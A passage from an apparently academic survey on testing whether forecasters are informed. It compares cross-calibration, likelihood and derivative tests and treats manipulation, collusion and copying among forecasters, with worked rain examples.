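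Foster and Vohra's randomising forecaster nevertheless passes the calibration test on every sequence. It can do this because randomising means choosing at random among uncountably many fixed rules. Each rule passes only on a category one set of sequences, but for every sequence, the forecaster almost certainly draws a rule that passes. So a good test can still be manipulable, as Olszewski and Sandroni first showed. Proposition 2 is a stronger guarantee because it also covers randomised strategies.

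A tester willing to ignore category one sets of distributions can also prevent manipulation with a single forecaster. *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) presents a non-manipulable test, based on calibration, that fails informed forecasters under at most a category one set of true distributions. Stewart's likelihood test has a similar guarantee. This guarantee may be of little use to an informed forecaster who fails, especially since category one sets can include the simplest distributions. Under cross-calibration, an informed forecaster passes in the long run with probability one, whatever the true distribution, although an uninformed forecaster may sometimes pass too.

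### How the guarantees compare with those of the likelihood test

Cross-calibration and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's likelihood test offer different guarantees:

| | Likelihood test | Cross-calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The better of two forecasters, or a tie | A pass or fail for each of any number of forecasters |
| Informed forecaster | Very likely to win, unless the rival is nearly right on all but K days | Passes with probability one in the long run |
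| Uninformed forecaster against an informed one | For every strategy, likely to lose under at least one true distribution | For every strategy, fails with probability one outside a category one set of true distributions |
| Time needed | K is the same for every true distribution and every rival | Finite, but may have no single bound for all cases |

To see why the time may have no single bound, suppose the chance of rain is 39.9% every day. With five intervals, A announces 20–40% and B announces 40–60%. The frequency of rain tends to 39.9%, so B eventually fails. But it takes about a million days to distinguish 39.9% from 40% with reasonable confidence. If the chance were 39.99%, it would take about a hundred million days. Feinberg and Stewart show that, for each true distribution and each strategy, there is a date by which the informed forecaster is very likely to be ahead on a finite version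 of the test. But the organiser knows neither the distribution nor the strategy, so cannot work out that date. Al-Najjar and Weinstein avoid the problem by counting forecasts within ε of the truth as good enough.

Cross-calibration has the advantage that it can fail every forecaster when none is informed. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, a coin is fair, but one contestant forecasts 60% and the other 10%. The likelihood test still picks a winner, whereas cross-calibration fails both if its intervals are narrow enough to separate 50% from 60%. Since an informed forecaster would pass, the organiser learns that neither contestant is informed. A pass is harder to interpret when there may be no informed contestant, and Feinberg and Stewart propose a stricter version of the test for that case. An honest forecaster who knows only part of the truth can also fail, so a fail doesn't prove dishonesty.

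The width of the intervals can determine whether an overconfident forecaster like A passes cross-calibration. A rounds 90% and 10% to 100% and 0%, and so loses the likelihood test the first time one of those forecasts is wrong. With five intervals, A passes cross-calibration because 90% and 100% fall into the same interval. With twenty, A's forecasts of 100% fall into the 95–100% interval, but it rains on only 90% of those days, so A fails. B fails too, so the test no longer distinguishes a knowledgeable but overconfident forecaster from one who knows nothing about the weather.

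Sorting forecasts into intervals can also hide a large difference in likelihood. *On Comparison Of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes two forecasters in a place where it happens to rain every day. The first starts by giving equal odds to two theories, that it will always rain and that each day is a fair coin flip. The second gives rain a chance of 1 − 1/(t + 2) on day t, which is 67% on the first day, 75% on the second and 80% on the third. Both forecasters soon announce the top interval every day, and both pass. But the first gave the whole sequence a probability of about one half, while the second gave the first t days only 2/(t + 2). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 25 to 1 after 100 days and 250 to 1 after 1,000, and it grows without limit.

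Kavaler and Smorodinsky consider this a weakness of cross-calibration as a way to compare forecasters. Whether it matters depends on how people use the forecasts. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella loses almost nothing by following the second forecaster after the first few days. An insurer pricing a policy that pays out on the first dry day would care much more about the difference between a one-in-a-hundred chance and almost no chance.

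### How many profiles there are to fill

With n intervals and M forecasters, there are n^M possible profiles. Ten intervals give 10 profiles for one forecaster, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. For each profile, estimating a frequency near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 100 days. Doing this for all 1,000 profiles would take at least 100,000 days, or about 270 years of daily forecasts.

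Real forecasters often agree, so many profiles would stay empty and the organiser would need fewer days than this. But the profiles in which they disagree most would fill most slowly, and those are the most useful for telling the forecasters apart. Using five intervals instead of ten reduces the number of profiles for three forecasters from 1,000 to 125, but forecasts of 62% and 78% then count as the same.

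Strähl and Ziegel also warn that the number of groups must be small relative to the number of observations. They extend cross-calibration to forecasts of quantities, such as the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, and propose regression-based tests that do not require sorting. Suppose a forecaster gives the outcome a 30% chance of falling below a certain level. One of these tests checks whether the contestants' forecasts help to predict if it will.

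The likelihood test doesn't require sorting, so every day on which the forecasts differ contributes to the same ratio. Adding a third contestant leaves the ratio between the first two unchanged. In cross-calibration, a third contestant can split each of the first two contestants' profiles into as many as ten smaller ones, even if it chooses intervals at random.

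## When to name a winner and when to withhold the verdict

The likelihood test picks whichever forecaster is ahead, however small the lead. Cross-calibration can pass both forecasters even when one gave far more probability to what happened. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On Comparison of Experts*, started with the properties a fair comparison should have and then looked for the tests that have them. Their tests have three possible verdicts: the first forecaster, the second, or undecided.

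### The requirements

The daily forecasts of two forecasters, f and g, imply probabilities f(E) and g(E) for any event E. Multiplying a forecaster's daily probabilities gives the probability of any finite sequence of weather, and these probabilities determine the probability of every event, even one about the infinite future, such as "in the long run it rains on half of all days". If f is informed, f(E) is the true probability of E.

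Let T(f, g) be 1 if the test names f, 0 if it names g, and ½ if it is undecided. The test may use only the outcomes and the forecasts that the contestants actually made. Kavaler and Smorodinsky ask for three properties:

- **Anonymous.** The verdict depends on the forecasts and not on who made them, so T(g, f) = 1 − T(f, g). If the two always agree, the test must be undecided.
- **Error-free.** The test never favours the rival of a forecaster whose probabilities are correct: f(T = 0) = 0 and g(T = 1) = 0.
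- **Reasonable.** If f gives an event some probability and g gives it none, f must have some chance of winning when it happens: f(E) > 0 and g(E) = 0 imply f(E and T = 1) > 0. The same holds with f and g exchanged.

A test that is always undecided is anonymous and error-free, but useless. The reasonableness condition excludes it by requiring a verdict, at least sometimes, after an event to which one forecaster gave probability zero. Such an event can be a long-run pattern rather than one day's weather. If f forecasts a 60% chance of rain every day and g forecasts 50%, neither ever rules out rain or a dry day, but g gives probability zero to rain on 60% of days in the long run.

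### The derivative test

Kavaler and Smorodinsky's own test uses the ratio R from the likelihood test, which is g's product divided by f's. The test names f if R tends to zero, names g if 1/R tends to zero, and gives no verdict otherwise. Even a lead of a million to 1 is not enough if it stops growing. They call this the derivative test because, in measure theory, the limit of R is the derivative of one distribution with respect to the other.

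The test is error-free because, by Ville's inequality, R has probability zero of growing without limit when f is correct.

To see that the test is reasonable, take an event E with g(E) = 0 and consider the part of E where R settles at 1/100 or more. On that part, g's probability is at least a hundredth of f's. Since g(E) = 0, f's probability there must also be zero. The same argument works for any other positive level. When f is correct, R settles at some value with probability one, so it tends to zero on almost all of E and the test names f.

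An ordinary significance test treats one hypothesis as the default and either rejects it or does not, so reducing one kind of error increases the other. The derivative test treats both forecasters alike and reduces both errors to zero, but in exchange it sometimes gives no verdict.

### Why there is essentially no other test

Any other test that meets the requirements gives the same verdicts, except on a set of outcomes to which both forecasters assign probability zero. If f is correct, neither test names g, so the two tests can differ only when one names f and the other is undecided.

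Let E be the event that T names f while the derivative test is undecided, and suppose f(E) > 0. If g(E) were zero, the derivative test would have to name f somewhere in E because it is reasonable, but it is undecided throughout E. So g(E) > 0, which means T has a positive chance of naming f when g is correct, and T is not error-free. The same argument, with the two tests exchanged, covers the case where the derivative test names f while T is undecided.

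A reasonable test that gives verdicts more freely than the derivative test therefore makes mistakes. But the theorem does not cover sequences that both forecasters consider impossible. If a coin is fair and the forecasts for heads are always 60% and 10%, both forecasters give probability zero to heads coming up on half of all flips in the long run. The derivative test names the 60% forecaster, but a test that gave no verdict on such sequences would also meet the requirements.

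The derivative test's verdict also doesn't depend on any finite number of early days, unless a forecaster gave 0% to something that happened on one of them. Kavaler and Smorodinsky value this because a forecaster with the right kind of model may need time to estimate its parameters. Among anonymous, reasonable tests that ignore early days, every real alternative to theirs has a chance of error as close to 100% as one likes for some pair of forecasters. Any such alternative has some chance of naming the wrong forecaster, and after a suitable stretch of weather that mistake becomes almost certain. If both forecasters are then changed to predict that opening stretch with certainty, the verdict stays the same, so the mistake is almost certain from day one.

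### A grade for each day

No real contest lasts long enough for R to tend to anything. The graded test from *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, by Kavaler and Smorodinsky, gives a result every day instead. With f and g now standing for the two products so far, f's grade is

f / (f + g),

and g's grade is the remainder. Both start at ½.

The requirements change to match. For every ε below ½ and every event E, error-free now means that

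f(E and f's final grade is below ε) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × g(E and f's final grade is below ε).

With ε at 5%, the factor ε/(1 − ε) is 1/19, so a correct forecaster has at most a 1-in-19 chance of ending with a grade below 5%. Reasonable now means that if g(E) is positive and f(E) is less than ε/(1 − ε) times g(E), then g assigns a positive probability to both E happening and f's final grade being below ε.

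Again, all tests that meet the requirements give the same final grades, but their grades on a given day can differ. Suppose f predicts a fair coin and g predicts heads with certainty. Five heads in a row are 32 times as likely under g as under f, which gives f a grade of 3%. A test that tripled this ratio along this one sequence would give f a grade of 1%. Both grades tend to zero as the heads continue, so both tests meet the requirements.

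An organiser with a closing date can choose to name a leader only if the ratio has reached a threshold such as 20 to 1 by then. This rule is no longer error-free, but it keeps the chance of naming an informed forecaster's rival to at most 5%.

### One day's disagreement

Kavaler and Smorodinsky use a simple contest to show that the plain likelihood test can err. The true chance of rain on day one is 90%. The informed forecaster f says 90%, and g says 100%. From day two, both give the same, correct forecasts, so the likelihood ratio stays the same after that first day.

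| | Rain on day one (probability 90%) | Dry on day one (probability 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| g's product divided by f's | 1.11 | 0 |
| Plain likelihood test | names g | names f |
| Derivative test | undecided | names f |
| Grades of f and g | 0.47 and 0.53 | 1 and 0 |

The plain test picks the wrong forecaster nine times out of ten. If the true chance were 99%, it would pick the wrong one 99 times out of 100, based on nearly equal grades of 0.497 and 0.503.

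This does not contradict Al-Najjar and Weinstein's theorem that the informed forecaster very probably wins *or* the rival was nearly right on all but K days. Here g was wrong on one day. The theorem's guarantee is enough for someone who wants good forecasts, since that person loses nothing by following g from day two, but it is not enough for f, who may have lost a prize.

A contestant could create such a lead deliberately. Stewart describes how a forecaster competing against the tester's own predictable forecasts could differ from them until the ratio is favourable, then copy them forever. His test prevents this by also requiring that the squared gaps between the two forecasts sum to infinity. The derivative test needs no extra condition, because a lead that has stopped growing never counts as a win.

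### Cross-calibration as a comparison

Cross-calibration passes or fails each forecaster separately, but we can also use it to compare two forecasters. If one passes and the other fails, we name the one who passes as the winner, and otherwise we withhold the verdict. Any test of single forecasters can be turned into a comparison this way. In the rain example, ordinary calibration would give no verdict between A and B, while cross-calibration makes A the winner.

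The comparison is error-free because, as Feinberg and Stewart proved, an informed forecaster passes with probability one whatever the others do. But Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that it is not reasonable. In their example, the first day is dry and it rains every day afterwards. Forecaster f predicts this sequence with certainty, while g is certain of rain every day and so is wrong on day one. This error does not affect the result, because cross-calibration examines only forecast profiles that recur forever, and the profile of day one occurs once. From day two on, both forecasters announce the top interval and it always rains, so both pass.

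The comparison gives no verdict on a sequence to which f gave probability one and g gave probability zero. An organiser who uses cross-calibration can trust its verdicts in the long run, but a result of "both passed" is not a sign that the two forecasters did about equally well.

### Why no test can always decide

An ideal test would name the informed forecaster with probability one whenever the two forecasters' distributions differ. Whether such a test exists depends on how the distributions are related.

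If the distribution g is absolutely continuous with respect to f, every event with probability zero under f also has probability zero under g. An error-free test can then never name g, even when g is correct, because naming g must have probability zero under f and therefore has probability zero under g. The test also can't be certain to name f when f is correct. If it were, every other verdict would have probability zero under f, and therefore under g, so the test would wrongly be certain to name f when g is correct.

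For example, suppose g predicts a fair coin, while f starts with equal odds on a fair coin and on a coin that always lands heads. If the coin is fair, the first tail makes f certain of it. From then on the two forecasters agree, and g's lead stays at exactly 2 to 1, so g ends with a grade of 2/3. No error-free test can favor g more strongly, because f gives every event at least half the probability that g gives it.

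At the other extreme, f and g may be mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability one under f and zero under g. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that an ideal test exists for a set of forecasters exactly when any two of them with different distributions are mutually singular. If a test is ideal, the event that it names f has probability one under f and zero under g, so f and g are mutually singular. Conversely, if the set meets this condition, every reasonable test is ideal for it.

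When each forecaster gives one constant probability of rain, the tester can name whoever gave the right figure, because the long-run frequency cannot be both 60% and 61%. This guarantee holds only in the long run. Telling 60% from 61% at odds of 20 to 1 takes about 14,000 days.

### Forecasters who come to agree

Many honest disagreements are undecidable. For example, two Bayesians may watch the same coin without knowing its chance of heads. One starts from a uniform prior, under which every chance is equally plausible. The other starts from a Beta(2,2) prior, which has density 6θ(1 − θ) at chance θ and so favours values near 1/2. After n heads in t flips, the first forecasts heads with probability (n + 1)/(t + 2) and the second with probability (n + 2)/(t + 4).

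Their forecasts soon become almost identical, and the ratio of their products settles at the ratio of the two prior densities at the coin's actual chance of heads. For a fair coin the densities are 1 and 1.5, so the grades settle at 0.4 and 0.6:

| Chance of heads | Final grade, uniform prior | Final grade, Beta(2,2) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
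| 99% | 0.94 | 0.06 |

After 100 flips of a fair coin, 50 of them heads, the grades are already within a quarter of a percentage point of these values, and a million more flips would hardly change them. Under the plain likelihood test, the second forecaster would win.

That could easily be a mistake. Suppose someone secretly picks the coin's chance of heads uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. The first forecaster is then informed, because its forecast of (n + 1)/(t + 2) is the true probability given the past flips. But the second forecaster leads in the long run whenever the hidden chance is between about 21% and 79%, so the plain test gives the wrong winner 58% of the time.

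A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins explains why data cannot help here. As Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) state it in *Merging and testing opinions*, if g is correct and absolutely continuous with respect to f, then f merges with g, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. They also prove that if f gives every finite sequence of outcomes some probability, then some error-free test can name a correct g except when f merges with g.

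Two forecasters can come to agree closely about the next day without merging. One who learns a constant 30% chance of rain by the rule (n + 1)/(t + 2) soon nearly matches one who knows it. But the informed forecaster is certain that the long-run frequency will be exactly 30%, while the learner gives that exact frequency probability zero, however long the record. Stewart shows that the squared gaps between their forecasts add up to infinity, which is enough for the likelihood ratio in favour of the informed forecaster to grow without limit. Judged by its average logarithm, though, the ratio takes about 36,000 days to reach 100 to 1. By contrast, the gap between the two Bayesians' forecasts after t flips is less than 1/t, so the squared gaps have a finite sum.

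How much an undecided verdict matters depends on what it is for. Stewart cites a result by Echenique and Shmaya that a patient decision maker loses by using a wrong theory only if the likelihood ratio against it is unbounded. A verdict that stays at 0.4 against 0.6 forever is therefore acceptable to someone choosing whose forecasts to follow, but someone awarding a prize for knowledge can't use it to pick a winner.

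Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, proves a related result without assuming that any distribution is true. Both forecasters repeatedly give probabilities for the entire future. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of play money against each, bets at the odds each forecaster's probabilities imply, and may not go into debt. Vovk constructs a betting strategy under which either the two sets of forecasts converge or the bettor's capital against at least one forecaster grows without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

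A one-day version shows the mechanism. Let H be the sum, over the possible outcomes, of the square root of f's probability times g's. H is below 1 whenever the forecasts differ. The bettor chooses bets that multiply the capital against f by √(g/f)/H and the capital against g by √(f/g)/H, where f and g are the probabilities given to what actually happens. The product of these factors is 1/H², whatever the outcome. For rain forecasts of 60% and 10%, H is 0.845, so the product of the two capitals grows by 40% a day, and at least one of them must grow without limit if the disagreement continues. If rain is a fair coin flip, this strategy makes money only against the 10% forecaster, so it doesn't discredit the 60% forecaster, who is also wrong.

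### When only one choice has a visible result

All these tests use the outcome of every event. A tester who compares advice about what to do often sees only the result of the chosen option. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, gives the example of a government that acts and an opposition that recommends something else. One of them knows everything the other knows and more, and each wants only to win the test. The public scores every round by a fixed rule and compares the averages.

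If both sides commit to a choice at the same time, there is a scoring rule that identifies the better informed side in the long run. If one side responds to the other's choice, as an opposition usually does, no scoring rule can do this in general. One exception is when the only choice is between a risky project and a safe alternative. A scoring rule can then identify the better informed side if the adviser speaks first, but not if the decision maker does.

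Even where identifying the better informed side works, it distorts decisions. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring rule can both identify that side and guarantee more than half of the best attainable benefit. Choosing at random already achieves half. Comparisons of forecasts typically avoid this conflict because they give forecasters a reason to report their most accurate probabilities.

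## When no contestant is informed, or contestants copy or collude

Suppose two copies of B enter the rain contest, each forecasting 50% every day. Their products are always equal, so the likelihood test declares a tie, as it would between two copies of A, who know each day's chance of rain. Cross-calibration does not distinguish the two pairs either. Both Bs pass because they produce a single forecast profile and it rains on half of the days.

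B takes about 150 days on average to reach a lead of 20 to 1 over an equally ignorant rival who always says 60%. An informed forecaster would do no better if the chance of rain were 50% every day.

### One uninformed forecaster against known rivals

Feinberg and Stewart also studied cross-calibration when no forecaster is informed. They show that an uninformed forecaster who knows the rivals' strategies can pass the test with probability one, whatever weather occurs. Such a forecaster knows how each rival chooses forecasts, including the probabilities behind any random choices, but not the result of today's random draw.

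For example, suppose the rival announces 80–100% on odd days and 0–20% on even days. The uninformed forecaster can be calibrated within every profile by running Foster and Vohra's randomised procedure separately on odd and even days. For rivals who randomise, Feinberg and Stewart rely on Ehud Lehrer's 2001 theorem that a single forecaster can manipulate tests of this kind.

Without an informed contestant, then, the most a tester can hope for is a test that all but one of the contestants fail.

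### The strict test

In ordinary cross-calibration, neighbouring intervals share a boundary. If one contestant announces 20–40%, the other announces 40–60%, and it rains on exactly 40% of those days in the long run, both pass. Feinberg and Stewart's strict version removes the overlap by excluding the upper end of every interval except the top one, so 20–40% no longer includes 40%. Two contestants who announce different intervals on infinitely many days can no longer both pass.

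Their Proposition 4 concerns two or more uninformed forecasters who randomise independently. Whatever strategies they use, the weather sequences on which at least two of them have any chance of passing together form a category one set, which is topologically small but may still be very probable. So among M uninformed contestants, at least M − 1 fail with probability one under every true distribution outside a category one set.

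The proof relies on how hard it is for independent forecasters to keep agreeing. To pass together, two forecasters must announce the same interval on all but finitely many days. If each tosses a coin every day to choose between two intervals, the chance that they agree ten days running is 1 in 1,024. Independent forecasters can agree forever only if both have almost stopped randomising.

Feinberg and Stewart make this precise. Suppose the weather sequence is fixed and, after some history, the two forecasters will agree forever with probability above η. If η is close enough to 1, both follow one particular path of forecasts with probability above 1 − n(1 − η), where n is the number of intervals. With five intervals and a 99% chance of permanent agreement, that probability is above 95%.

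From then on, both are in effect following a fixed rule, and a fixed rule is calibrated only on a category one set of sequences. There are countably many histories, so the proof needs only countably many fixed rules, and the sequences on which at least one of them is calibrated still form a category one set. A lone forecaster can pass on every sequence by randomising, but randomising makes two independent forecasters disagree.

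The two copies of B pass the strict test too, because it rains on half of the days in the rain example and 50% is well inside their interval. Proposition 4 rules out a pair of strategies that works on every sequence, but it allows exceptions such as the rain example.

### What the strict test costs informed forecasters

The strict test can fail an informed forecaster. In Feinberg and Stewart's example, rain is independent from day to day, and its chance rises toward a boundary between two intervals. With five intervals, let the chance on day t be 20% − 1/e^t, starting on day two, so that it is 15.0% on day three and 19.995% on day ten. An informed forecaster announces the bottom interval every day, and the true chance is always inside it. But the frequency of rain tends to exactly 20%, which belongs to the next interval, so the forecaster fails.

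The strict test fails informed forecasters under "most" distributions, in the topological sense that Proposition 4 uses. Any true distribution can be changed so that, after a thousand unaltered days, the chance of rain stays at 19.9% until the frequency of rain in the bottom interval is close to 19.9%. Later stretches at 19.99%, 19.999% and so on can bring the frequency ever closer to 20%. An informed forecaster fails under any distribution with infinitely many such stretches, and all other distributions form a category one set.

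An organiser can learn little about ordinary weather from either result. An informed forecaster passes the strict test in the rain example and whenever the chance of rain is constant.

### Contestants who coordinate

Proposition 4 requires the forecasters to randomise independently. They may react to each other's past forecasts, but they may not share today's random draw. Feinberg and Stewart point out that forecasters who shared it could act as one. Two contestants could both run Foster and Vohra's procedure with the same random numbers and give identical forecasts every day. Checking one given the other's forecasts would then be the same as checking one alone, and a single uninformed forecaster can pass that test. Keeping the two apart during the contest would not prevent this, because they could exchange the random numbers beforehand.

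Sandroni and Olszewski (2009) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*. According to the summary in Barreras and Riascos (2019), *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, two uninformed experts can independently pass a comparative test, even if the tester has infinitely many data points. This extends Sandroni and Olszewski's earlier theorems about single forecasters, which apply to tests that pass informed forecasters. The strict test does not always pass informed forecasters, so Proposition 4 can also hold. The result is also consistent with Al-Najjar and Weinstein's theorem, which assumes that one of the two contestants is informed.

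Two uninformed forecasters can pass a softer calibration test without sharing random numbers. Foster and Hart describe deterministic procedures that guarantee *continuous calibration*, in which a forecast near the edge of an interval counts partly towards the neighbouring one. Two people who apply the same procedure to the same weather record will give the same forecasts every day, even if they have never communicated. If the organiser uses this softer standard to check each forecaster given the other's forecasts, both will pass whatever the weather.

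Colluders can also spread their forecasts out. Suppose 1,024 accomplices each predict a different sequence of ten wet or dry days with complete certainty. Together they cover every possible sequence, so one of them will be right on all ten days. If each day has an independent 50% chance of rain and an informed forecaster says 50% every day, that accomplice finishes ahead by a likelihood ratio of 1,024 to 1.

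By Ville's inequality, the chance that any of m colluding rivals ever leads an informed forecaster by c to 1 is at most m/c, because the average of their likelihood ratios against that forecaster is a supermartingale starting at 1. To keep this risk at 5% with ten rivals, the organiser has to require a lead of 200 to 1, instead of the 20 to 1 that is enough with one rival.

### Paying contestants to stay out

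Feinberg and Stewart suggest that incentives might discourage collusion, but leave the question open. Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that keeps uninformed experts out of the contest, and it works even with a single event. Each expert receives the rival's Brier score minus their own, plus a small bonus.

With a bonus of 0.10 in the rain example, A expects to gain 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.26 per day against B, and B expects to lose 0.06 per day against A. An informed expert always expects to earn at least the bonus and therefore accepts the contract. An uninformed expert who judges the contract by its worst case, which is facing an informed rival, refuses it.

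The contract depends heavily on that caution. If B thinks the rival is equally likely to be A or another B, B expects to gain 0.02 (half of 0.10 minus half of 0.06) and accepts. Two Bs who have agreed to give the same forecast run no risk, and each collects 0.10 every day. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge that uninformed experts with identical forecasts can always secure a payment, so the contract works only if the experts are uncertain about each other.

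### Copying a rival's forecast

If forecasts were not simultaneous, a contestant C who knew nothing about the weather could tie with A by copying A's forecast.

C can do even better if A is miscalibrated. Foster and Hart call it *calibeating* when a forecaster beats a rival's Brier score by at least the rival's calibration score. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration and refinement scores, so a forecaster who calibeats a rival has a Brier score no higher than the rival's refinement score. To calibeat A, C waits for each of A's forecasts and then announces how often it rained on the earlier days when A made the same forecast.

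This works on every sequence, even if an adversary chooses both the weather and A's forecasts. After t days, C's Brier score is above A's refinement score by at most

k(ln t + 1)/t,

where k is the number of different forecasts that A uses. With two forecasts, the bound is 0.016 after 1,000 days.

The overconfident A says 99.9% and 0.1% instead of 90% and 10%. C soon learns that it rains on about 90% of A's 99.9% days, and forecasts 90% on those days. A's long-run Brier score is 0.0998 and C's is 0.09. If C repeats A's number the first time each forecast comes up, C's expected score is better than A's after about 80 days.

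The likelihood test favours C far more strongly. To avoid forecasting 0% or 100%, C can add one to the number of wet days and two to the total number of days before dividing. Suppose that after 100 days A has announced each of its two forecasts 50 times, and each has been wrong five times. C then leads by more than 90 trillion to 1, although everything C knows about tomorrow's weather comes from A.

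A calibration check on C would not reveal the copying. Foster and Hart show that a randomised version of the method calibeats the rival and is itself calibrated. If A is perfectly calibrated, C is not guaranteed to beat A's Brier score, but still matches it in the long run.

C can also calibeat several rivals at once by sorting the days by the combination of their forecasts. Days accumulate in each combination as slowly as they do in cross-calibration. With three rivals who each use ten forecasts, k is 1,000 and the bound is still above 1 after 10,000 days. A Brier score for rain cannot exceed 1, so that bound guarantees nothing. Foster and Hart give a more complicated method with a smaller error.

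An organiser should therefore collect every forecast before revealing any. In the rain example, the organiser can then safely publish the forecasts each evening, because knowing yesterday's coin flip doesn't help anyone predict today's. But when contestants update their forecasts of the same event, such as an election, daily publication lets them copy each other. If A's forecast moves by at most one percentage point a day, a contestant who repeats A's forecast from the day before is always within a point of A. Forecasts for such questions have to stay sealed until the outcome is known.

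### What agreement is worth

Contestants may agree even when they are wrong. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between rival experts. He argues that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong.

Suppose each of two experts answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and the novice starts with even odds. One expert's "yes" raises the odds of yes to 4 to 1. If the other answers independently and also says yes, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the other repeats whatever the first says, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and ten more experts who did the same would not change them.

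Partial independence has some value. If the second expert always endorses the first one's correct answers but catches one in five of the mistakes, agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 1/0.8, raising them from 4:1 to 5:1.

Agreement doesn't prove copying either, since two informed forecasters always give the same probability. The organiser needs to know how the contestants arrived at their forecasts, including when they are AI models that share the same errors.

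### Using the tester's own beliefs as the rival

A tester who is willing to form beliefs about the weather can enter those beliefs as a contestant, as in Stewart's likelihood test. The expert passes if two conditions hold:

- the expert's product eventually stays above the tester's by some fixed proportion; and
- the squared gaps between their daily forecasts add up to infinity.

In the rain example, suppose the tester believes that a fair coin sets each day's chance of rain at 90% or 10%, but cannot see the coin. The tester, like B, then forecasts 50% every day. A's forecast is forty points from the tester's every day, and A's product grows relative to the tester's, so A passes. B and any copies of B fail because their forecasts never differ from the tester's. An uninformed forecaster who picks 90% or 10% at random meets the second condition, but that forecaster's product shrinks relative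 to the tester's by about 40% on a typical day.

Stewart's general result follows the same logic. If the tester's beliefs are right, the tester is better informed than an uninformed expert, because the tester's forecast is the correct probability for anyone who knows only the past. The ratio of the uninformed expert's product to the tester's then shrinks to zero whenever the squared gaps between their forecasts add up to infinity. An informed expert pulls ahead of the tester under the same condition.

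Let ε be the probability, according to the tester's beliefs, that the squared gaps between the tester's forecasts and the true chances have a finite sum. An informed expert passes with probability 1 − ε, and an uninformed expert passes with probability zero, even if that expert knows the tester's beliefs.

The test is useless when ε is large. A tester who is sure that the chance of rain is either 30% every day or 70% every day will usually know which within a few weeks. The squared gaps then have a finite sum, so even an informed expert fails. Stewart considers this a small loss, because a tester who learns that fast has little need for an expert.

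A tester's mistaken beliefs are a more serious problem. If the true chance of rain is 50% every day and the tester forecasts 50%, an informed expert fails because their forecasts are the same. If the true chance is 70% but the tester keeps forecasting 50%, an uninformed expert passes by learning the frequency from past days. Passing therefore shows that the expert's forecasts were better than the tester's, which does not require knowing the true chances.

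Stewart also questions the demand that a test pass informed experts under every true distribution. Suppose a tester changes a test to fail anyone whose forecasts follow one particular distribution. The change harms the tester only if they take seriously a belief that gives that exact distribution a positive probability. To justify the demand, the tester would need to hold such a belief for every possible distribution, which Stewart calls a strong form of aversion to ambiguity.

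Federico Echenique and Eran Shmaya keep that demand in *You Won't Harm Me If You Fool Me* (2008), and give up on detecting every uninformed expert. As Stewart describes their result, there is a test that passes informed experts and under which an uninformed expert who passes does little harm to a patient tester, meaning one who cares about results over a long period. The two approaches make opposite concessions:

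| | Stewart | Echenique and Shmaya |
|---|---|---|
| Informed expert | May fail if the tester would learn the true chances quickly | Passes |
| Uninformed expert | Fails with probability one, according to the tester's beliefs | May pass |
| Cost of a wrong verdict to a patient tester | Small | Small |

An expert can fool a tester without doing much harm if the tester uses a simple rule. The tester follows the expert's forecasts until the tester's own product is 20 times the expert's, and then dismisses the expert. This rule dismisses an informed expert at most 5% of the time, by Ville's inequality, whatever the true distribution. An uninformed expert may survive forever, but only by staying close to the tester's forecasts or doing well when they differ. If the tester's beliefs are right, the chance that an expert differs from the tester by twenty points or more on 225 days and still survives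 is at most 5%, by the bound behind the formula for K.

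## Comparing forecasters who each know part of the truth

Real contestants usually know only part of what determines the weather. Suppose the chance of rain starts at 50%. A low barometer raises it by 20 percentage points and a high one lowers it by 20. A west wind raises it by another 20 points and an east wind lowers it by 20. Each clue points to rain half the time, independently of the other. The chance of rain is therefore 90% when both clues point to rain, 10% when both point to dry weather, and 50% when they conflict.

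Forecaster D reads the barometer and ignores the wind. When the barometer is low, the chance of rain is 90% or 50%, depending on the wind, so D says 70%. When the barometer is high, D says 30%. Forecaster W watches only the wind, and also says 70% or 30%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but neither knows the true chance.

### Why two honest forecasters can both fail

Cross-calibration sorts the days by both forecasts:

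| D's forecast | W's forecast | Share of days | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 25% | 90% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 25% | 10% |

With five intervals, a forecast of 70% falls into 60–80% and a forecast of 30% into 20–40%. In every profile, the frequency of rain is outside both contestants' intervals, so both fail, even though each was honest and made the best possible use of the clue they had. When both say 70%, each has a separate reason to expect rain, and neither forecast accounts for the other contestant's reason.

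D next competes against F, who sees both clues. On days when D forecasts a 70% chance of rain, F forecasts 90% or 50%, depending on the wind. F passes and D fails because the frequency of rain matches F's forecast in both cases.

An organiser can still tell D from a fraud. Suppose G tosses a coin every day to choose between forecasting 70% and 30%. In a contest between G and W, G fails but W passes, because it rains on 70% of W's 70% days whatever G forecasts. When D replaces G, D's forecasts split W's 70% days into days when it rains 90% of the time and days when it rains 50% of the time, so W fails. D's forecasts therefore contain information that W's lack. If two forecasters are each calibrated alone but both fail when tested against each other, each has information the other lacks.

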